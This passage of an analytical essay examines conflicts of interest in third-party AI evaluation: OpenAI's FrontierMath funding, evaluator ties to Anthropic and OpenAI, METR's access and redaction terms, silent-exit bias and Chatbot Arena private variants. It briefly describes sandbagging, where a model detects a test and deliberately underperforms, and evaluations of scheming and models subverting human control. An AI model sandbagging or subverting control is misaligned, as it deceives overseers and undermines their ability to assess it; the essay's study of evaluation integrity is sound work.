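Many of the mathematicians did not know any of this. Epoch told some of them, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying, and did not name the company. Epoch says the agreement allowed it to tell all of them that much. A mathematician who was willing to help measure AI but unwilling to help OpenAI improve it never had the chance to refuse. The research-ethics rules on payment would not have helped, because the problem was missing information rather than the size of the fee.

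The o3 result raised two concerns. OpenAI could have trained the model on the solutions, although Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to. OpenAI could also have used the benchmark during development to see which versions of a model did best, which would have given it an advantage over competitors even without training on the answers. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch could not "vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

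Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. There is no sign that its payment depended on how its models scored, so a ban on contingent fees would have changed nothing. By paying, OpenAI gained ownership of the problems, access to most of the answers and some control over when the public learned of its role, and each of these made an impressive result harder to trust.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without waiting for complaints. It also wrote individually to the mathematicians. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems was probably the most useful change, because it lets Epoch check a score without relying on OpenAI. However, OpenAI still owns those problems and has since commissioned a harder set from Epoch.

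### Goodfire, partly owned by one company and working for another

Goodfire is a start-up that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. In April 2025, Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round, which Menlo Ventures led. Goodfire said in *Announcing our $50M Series A* that the money would support its research and the development of its main product, Ember, "in partnership with customers". Goodfire was therefore a business with products to sell before it became an evaluator.

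In November 2026, Goodfire became one of four organisations assessing OpenAI from the inside, along with METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI is therefore letting a firm partly owned by Anthropic, a close competitor, examine its models. Goodfire might be harsh on OpenAI for Anthropic's benefit, or it might be lenient, because keeping OpenAI satisfied as a client would help Goodfire prosper and raise the value of Anthropic's stake. The direction of any bias is unclear. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate does not cover this case, because here an AI company owns part of the evaluator.

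OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire may be a more serious conflict. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A sale for more than $5 billion would be worth far more to Goodfire's shareholders than any fee for an assessment. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, which is some evidence that it doesn't make decisions based on money alone. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's staff know roughly how much the last one was worth.

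Goodfire's main task, though, is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. OpenAI has described its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but wrote that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That is a fair description. A consultant who privately helps a client find faults can do useful work despite the financial tie, because the client wants accurate advice. The tie becomes a problem if OpenAI or anyone else presents the work to the public as an independent assessment.

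Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a different kind of tie, having worked with OpenAI before. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier joint studies, including tests of OpenAI's training methods against scheming. Six Apollo staff will now spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. Few outsiders could be better prepared, but they may have to judge methods they have already helped OpenAI examine and improve, and people tend to be lenient about work they had a part in.

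### Accenture as customer, reseller and evaluator

Accenture had a large business relationship with Anthropic before Anthropic chose it as an evaluator. Stanciuc reports that it was already the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also earns money by helping other organisations adopt AI. Anthropic presented this as a qualification, saying that Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI would inform its evaluations.

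The experience is relevant, and a company that relies on Claude has good reason to want to know its faults. But Accenture's consultants also advise clients on adopting AI, and a report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass them and put off customers. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation, which may keep the evaluators somewhat separate from the consultants, though both work for the same parent company.

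Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small nonprofit would. The planned investment weakens this argument somewhat, because Accenture will presumably want a return on its $1 billion or more. It can get one only if AI companies keep hiring it, and they may be reluctant to hire a firm whose first major report seriously damaged its client. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, says that AI developers face growing pressure to show that their models are safe. That should increase demand for evaluators, but many clients may be looking for reassurance.

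### Fees or donors

The best argument for paid evaluation is that the work is skilled and somebody has to pay for it. OpenAI says that good assessment needs specialised expertise and "stable funding". If evaluators cannot offer careers, many of the people who know how to test these models will end up working for the companies that build them. A fee also lets an organisation take part without finding a rich supporter. METR has raised tens of millions of dollars while refusing money from these companies, but it is unusually well known, and a new group with an unfashionable speciality would be unlikely to do the same.

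Evaluators that refuse fees also have to depend on donors, who have their own interests. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His examples include Page Hedley, who worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder, before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. A METR board member was formerly a founding adviser to Transluce, which suggests that OpenAI's four assessors may be less independent of one another than they appear.

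Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if groups funded by oil investors' charities inspected BP and Shell. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the whole structure, however honest the individuals may be. He borrows METR's own test, under which a conflict of interest exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Many outsiders probably would have somewhat less trust, even if they still preferred a donor-funded report to one paid for by the tested company.

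Bass (2026) made a cruder version of the argument on social media. He claimed that METR depends financially on Good Ventures, a foundation that he says holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's published list of supporters does not include Good Ventures, but it does include pooled funds and does not show whose money went into them. Even so, a grant from a fund whose donors own Anthropic shares would be a much weaker tie than a salary from Anthropic, because Anthropic could not withdraw the grant.

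Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators will be too close to the industry to hold it to account. Bass thinks they have a financial reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI, since alarm brings in donations and strengthens the case for the regulation they want. A donor who owns AI shares and also fears an AI catastrophe could push an evaluator either to go easy on the industry or to exaggerate the dangers. Neither critic has identified a finding that a donor changed.

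A donor usually has less at stake in a particular report than the company under test, because a bad result could delay the company's product but is unlikely to make much difference to a wealthy donor's fortune. Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators study than over what they find. METR works mainly on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and its supporters presumably give because they share that concern. Even if its reports on the subject are accurate, harms that don't interest any wealthy donor may go untested.

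## Early access that can be withdrawn

An evaluator that refuses a company's fees can look for other funding, but it cannot test an unreleased model without access from the company. METR turns down money from AI companies to protect its independence, but it still needs their models and data, which a company can normally withdraw at any time.

### What access is worth to an evaluator

Access gives an evaluator evidence that nobody else outside the company has. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its own models, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low,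 but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR needed the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and to suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

Early access also lets an evaluator publish at a useful time. Outsiders without it can start work only after the company has decided that the model is safe enough to release. An early tester can have results ready on launch day, when journalists and customers are paying attention, and may influence what the company does before then. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst possible misuse. OpenAI says it changed the final procedure in response to their comments.

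Funders and recruits probably notice such work. In a progress report, METR (2025) listed its review of an Anthropic risk report and its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max among its recent achievements. METR has $71 million in new commitments, and several of the projects it plans to fund with that money would be hard to do well without AI companies' cooperation. These include evaluations of the companies' monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents. Researchers who want to study the newest models without working for the companies that build them have few other places to apply.

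An evaluator needs this access to test well, so it cannot simply give it up to keep its independence. OpenAI gave some cybersecurity and biology testers versions of its models without the usual safeguards. When a model refuses dangerous questions, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Other testers could read the model's chain of thought, which helped them look for sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

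Access alone isn't enough for good testing. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. But a second evaluator can repeat the tests and check the first one's results only if the company gives it access too.

### A model of repeated dealings

A simple calculation shows how the hope of being invited back could affect a report. Suppose each round of access is worth v to an evaluator, who values future rounds less and so multiplies the value of the next round by a discount factor d, the round after by d², and so on. The company renews access with probability p after a mild report and with a lower probability q after a harsh one.

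An evaluator that always writes mild reports gets v now and can expect dp × v from the next round, (dp)² × v from the one after that, and so on indefinitely, for a total of v/(1 − dp). If it always writes harsh reports, the total is v/(1 − dq).

Suppose, for illustration, that v = 1, d = 0.9, p = 0.95 and q = 0.6. The relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.855), or about 6.9 rounds of access, to the mild evaluator and 1/(1 − 0.54), or about 2.2 rounds, to the harsh one. Lowering the chance of renewal from 95% to 60% therefore reduces the value of the relationship by more than two-thirds, because an evaluator who loses one renewal also loses all the rounds that would have followed.

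Evaluators usually have to decide how strongly to word one awkward finding, not whether to be mild or harsh in every report. If an evaluator writes one harsh report and only mild ones after that, the relationship is worth 1 + (0.54 × 6.9), or about 4.7, rounds of access. That is about 2.2 fewer than if every report were mild.

The calculation assumes that every round is equally valuable, that the probabilities stay the same, and that a company that refuses access once never grants it again. It also assumes that a harsh report brings the evaluator no benefit, which is the least realistic assumption, because readers may then trust the evaluator more and donors may give more. With the numbers above, those benefits would have to be worth about 2.2 rounds of access for the evaluator to break even.

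The company's own interests could also reduce what an evaluator loses by writing a harsh report. Praise from an evaluator known to be tough is worth more to a company than praise from a lenient one, so a company that wants credibility might renew access after criticism almost as readily as after praise. If q were 0.9, the evaluator would lose only about a third of a round by writing one harsh report. The loss would be similar if q stayed at 0.6 but the evaluator cared mainly about the present, with d at 0.5. There would be no loss if the evaluator had a legal right to return whatever it wrote. Existing standards do little to change these odds, since even AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, doesn't deal with future access.

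### Approval, veto and redaction

A company that controls access can also set conditions on publication, which affect what the public learns even if the evaluator does not care about future invitations. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under those terms, an assessor may publish research from its work if the use is non-commercial, the publication reveals no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing.

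The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model that is not yet public on the proposed publication date, and any work the assessor produced using that model. Many results are therefore confidential until the model's release. The definition also applies to individual versions of a model, so a finding about an early version might remain confidential after OpenAI has released a later one. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

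OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. Both aims are legitimate, and a company will often spot factual mistakes that an outsider has missed. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after such a review. But the publication clause requires OpenAI's approval without limiting its reasons for refusing. An assessor with unfavorable findings has to trust that OpenAI will use the clause only for the two purposes it describes.

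On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment, meaning AI models acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

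The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review is good evidence that a company with a veto will sometimes allow strong criticism to be published, but it can't show how often companies use their vetoes, because the public would probably never hear about a blocked review.

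Jurkovic and colleagues started their work before Anthropic announced its embedded arrangement, and they expected different terms for later work. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of METR's six embedded staff under that arrangement. Anthropic can still require redactions. It explained that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the information to evaluators, who would publish their reasoned conclusions and what evidence they could. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

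A company that can redact a review but not veto it will find it harder to hide that the review took place, because redactions usually leave gaps that readers can see. But redactions can still remove most of what readers would need to judge the conclusions for themselves.

### The November assessment

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the best test so far of deep access combined with redaction. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data.

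In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what the team saw, which includes data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented, but in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

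METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and said it would not be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect. By contrast, in its spring pilot with four companies, METR had reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

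Anthropic's reason is plausible. Competitors would value details of how a leading company trains its models faster, and if AI research is already accelerating dangerously, helping others catch up could make matters worse. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything informative from a report on the speed of AI research, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed only what it had to.

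The public evidence does not settle the question by itself. It centres on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate from this index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR's choice of about two, rather than 1.4, rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

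The redactions may not have made Anthropic look better. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the redacted evidence for acceleration is stronger than the published evidence. METR was more cautious, saying that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. It is also hard to tell which redactions would serve Anthropic's interests, since evidence of rapid progress might alarm regulators but please investors.

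The assessment also revealed a general problem with deep access: the evaluator learns more, but the company may gain the right to remove a larger share of the report. An evaluator that tests a model through an API produces its own results, while an embedded evaluator relies much more on company records and staff interviews, nearly all of which are non-public.

### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

Anthropic describes METR's access as similar to an employee's, while OpenAI gives METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire only the resources each needs for an agreed task. Apollo, for instance, will see selected models, training data and monitoring records. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase of its work doesn't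 cover smaller runs.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let credible assessors in, but pointed out that this was not the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI has a large say in where the assessors look, and a company that suspected a problem in one part of its work could offer access to another. A narrow assignment still has some advantages, since a small team can finish it and readers know what it covered.

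Apollo has described its publication terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The limit on redactions is a useful protection in principle, but it may be hard to enforce because unfavourable findings will often depend on confidential evidence.

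The terms are stricter about what employees tell the assessors. Apollo cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can't find records of this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo cannot report it. It can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents one employee's misunderstanding from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over what its staff can reveal through Apollo.

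### Whether revocable access can check a company

SE Gyges thinks no such arrangement can restrain a company. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice", and METR has only about 35 employees to examine a company that employs thousands. Gyges argues that Anthropic could instead have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers beyond a right to publish.

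Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra thinks outside investigators should instead mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then see which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones.

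This is a serious answer to the incentive in the model above. If readers can compare an evaluator's wording with its evidence, a report that is lenient toward the company may damage the evaluator's reputation. But this works only if the evidence is published. Cotra acknowledged that redactions would make complete openness impossible, and six weeks later METR had to withhold most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Readers can still judge how METR handled the public data, but they can't check whether it interpreted the rest too kindly or too harshly.

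Anthropic gave METR access after METR had publicly criticized its work, which is some indication of how it reacts to harsh reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier Risk Report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the eleven-week assessment, and in October it gave six METR staff even deeper access.

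In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a separate article, writing that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

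This record suggests that, for METR and Anthropic, the chance of renewal after a harsh report is well above the 60% in the example. Other evaluators may be less secure. METR is the best-known organisation in the field, and Anthropic has publicly committed itself to embedded evaluation, so ending METR's access after a critical report would embarrass the company. Few people would notice if a company stopped inviting a small, obscure group. METR also agreed with Anthropic in both autumn reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low. It has yet to tell the company that a profitable model is too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder test of whether its access is secure.

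Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, but METR can tell people with more power that there is something they should look at. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted members of Congress to see the full November report. Legislators can reasonably make such a demand because METR had secured the right to disclose that important evidence was missing. An evaluator with access but no right to disclose redactions would be much less useful to them.

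### Early access for developers and commentators

Companies also give software developers, writers and video makers early access to unreleased models, which they may then review in public. In August 2025 the developer Simon Willison told his readers that OpenAI had invited him and four other developers to its offices to try GPT-5 before its release, while a film crew recorded them. He also disclosed that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had paid for his time. His review was favourable, although he did not consider GPT-5 a dramatic departure from earlier models.

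Early access is valuable to such reviewers because readers look for opinions on the day a model comes out, when everyone else has barely had time to try it. Reviewers therefore have much the same incentive to be mild as evaluators do, with fewer safeguards. A company can stop inviting a harsh critic without cancelling a contract or giving a reason, and it can favour people who already like its products. Readers can learn from disclosures about the reviews they see, but not about the people the company chose not to invite.

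## What AI companies are offered for taking part

Evaluators have to persuade AI companies to give them access. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will require some of these companies to undergo yearly audits from 2028. Where no such law applies, evaluators and governments have to give companies a reason to agree to voluntary testing.

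The simplest thing outside evaluators can offer a company is useful findings. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, describes several ways its members use outsiders. An outsider who repeats a company's own test may discover a scoring error, or find that small changes in prompt wording alter the result. Others apply methods the company has not tried. The Forum thinks outside help may be especially valuable in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the necessary data or expertise. A government institute with access to secret weapons research can therefore offer expertise that a company would struggle to hire.

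Evaluators can also offer credibility, because customers and regulators have more reason to believe a safety claim that an outsider has checked. The remaining offers mostly reduce the company's risk. If the company receives the results privately, it can fix a fault before anyone else learns of it. Advance notice of a report lets it correct mistakes and prepare a reply. Redaction protects its secrets, and the option to withdraw without public notice limits the damage if the test goes badly. Legal protection may make later lawsuits less expensive.

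Offering companies useful findings does not harm the public. But allowing redactions or letting companies withdraw without public notice can deprive the public of information, and legal protection for companies can make it harder for people injured by an AI system to win compensation.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot of February and March 2026, which included most of these offers. In a November 2025 progress report, METR had set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the assessments into a public report on the industry. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on the agreements.

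Each company gave METR access to its internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote a single public report of more than 300 pages, using only the non-public information that the companies approved for disclosure.

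A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of any non-public information, without the public being told. If it stayed, it could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

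The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. It was an improvement, but a company that disliked its private report could still keep its non-public information out of the public one by leaving silently before it approved anything.

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the pilot's design and some of its judgement calls. As a result, METR offered companies a silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It mentioned a redaction publicly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. The companies removed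 a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not flag every removal.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. An editor might cut such claims from any report, but readers can't tell whether METR was equally strict with weak claims that flattered the companies. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, which presumably made the pilot more attractive to whichever company would have ranked last. Such a comparison might have been the most useful part of the report for a regulator deciding which company to examine first.

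METR stood by its conclusions despite these concessions. It argued that it controlled the final text, disclosed any omission important to its main assessment, and received more non-public information from the companies than in earlier evaluations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) added that the breadth of the work and the depth of access had let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR also thought that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising than assessing a single model at release.

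These are good reasons to think the pilot was worth doing, but they are weaker evidence that the concessions did no harm, because METR itself judged which omissions mattered. A commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true as long as companies can refuse without serious consequences. METR wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

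### How silent exit changes the published results

Silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is, even if every published result is accurate. For example, 20 companies might begin an assessment, 10 of them with a serious safety problem. If 6 of those 10 leave after seeing their private results and all the others stay, the evaluator publishes results for 14 companies, of which 4, or about 29%, have a serious problem. The true figure is 50%.

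If a share p of companies has a problem and a fraction x of those companies leaves, the share of remaining companies with a problem is p(1 − x)/(1 − px). For example, if half of all companies have a problem and 90% of those leave, only about 9% of the published results would show a problem.

The formula assumes that sound companies never leave, but some might, perhaps because their staff are too busy or their lawyers are nervous. If 3 of the 10 sound companies also left, the published figure would rise to 4 out of 11, or 36%. If 6 left, it would be 4 out of 8, or 50%, which is the true figure. The bias therefore depends on how much more likely a company is to leave when it has something to hide, and outsiders cannot measure that.

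If the evaluator named the companies that left, readers would suspect all six of them. A company with a minor problem might then stay to avoid being mistaken for one with a major problem. But companies that already suspected they would do badly might never begin, so the evaluator would learn nothing about them and they would get no private report to help them fix the fault. This is the best argument for letting companies leave without being named. It is stronger when companies don't know what a test will find than when they have a fair idea and want to see whether an outsider will notice.

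METR's summary mentions no company leaving, though a promise of confidentiality would presumably have prevented METR from naming one. Readers can't tell whether a company missing from the list refused, left partway or was never asked. There are so few leading developers that even an unnamed count of departures might reveal which company left. A single departure can also matter a great deal in such a small group, because the company that leaves may be the one with the weakest safeguards.

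### Private testing on public leaderboards

Some public leaderboards let a company test several versions of a model in private and publish a score only for the best, whereas in a silent exit the company removes itself from the results. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. Companies that test unreleased models there get free feedback from many users, and the public doesn't see the scores of models the companies decide not to release.

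Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. If a company tests ten equally good variants, the highest score will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations of this random variation above their true level. The figure is about 0.6 for two variants and about 2 for 27. A company can therefore raise its published score without improving its model.

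*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta on the leaderboard between January and March 2025, as the company prepared to release Llama 4. It found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the site that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average. They also tested two different versions of a larger model, which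 scored 1059 and 1097.

The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points in one passage, and the gain from testing 20 at about 50 in another. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of variance and had nothing to do with real scores. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new users voted.

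LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but they don't remove any gain that comes from choosing the variant Arena's users like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit because, in its view, a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will end up with models that suit the leaderboard and are no better at anything else. A model's gain can come partly from real improvement and partly from a better fit to the leaderboard, and you can't tell from its score which effect is larger.

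The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. But the policy did not explicitly say that every developer could test multiple variants, so a smaller developer may well not have known that it could ask. LMArena promised to state this in the policy.

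Private testing also gives companies data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting.

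Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require neither. Companies may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete. If they later release a model that they tested anonymously, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, though the rules do not specify how many. This is broader than LMArena's original promise, which applied only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Once the site begins testing a model that is already public, the company cannot stop the test or hide the score.

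These rules don't require a company to disclose how many variants it tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much this matters on tests with fixed questions, where related variants tend to get the same questions wrong. Trying 27 related variants raises the lead a company needs for a convincing result as much as trying 5 to 19 unrelated ones would, depending on how alike the related variants are. Yang and Chen also found that, in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even with no hidden variants. Publishing the number of variants would help, but readers should distrust most small leads anyway.

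### Legal rewards for verification

Lawmakers, unlike evaluators, can offer companies a better position in court in return for having their AI systems checked. Several US proposals would create independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that a government licenses or designates to do the checking.

The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, offered broad legal protection as a reward for certification. It would have protected anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI system that a private body had certified, unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

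The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company running a fleet of self-driving cars on certified software. The company notices serious safety faults but keeps the cars on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable. The committee's staff thought this would discourage companies from looking for dangers after certification, because knowing about a danger could only help prove intentional misconduct. They also expected certifying bodies to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

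A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill. They argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate well, and that independent experts could set strong standards and give companies a reason to follow them. Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights if the standards turned out to be poor. Parts of the industry also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies.

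The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had been careful unless the pedestrian's family produced evidence to the contrary. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By July 2026 lawmakers were considering a much weaker clause, listed among the amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

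Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported the bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that it would add to a patchwork of state rules. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Companies do not have to use verification organisations, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating them.

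In the pedestrian's case, the court could now consider the audit alongside the other evidence. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this, so California's law gives companies little new reason to seek verification. It might deter some companies, because a family could presumably cite an audit that had found faults. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

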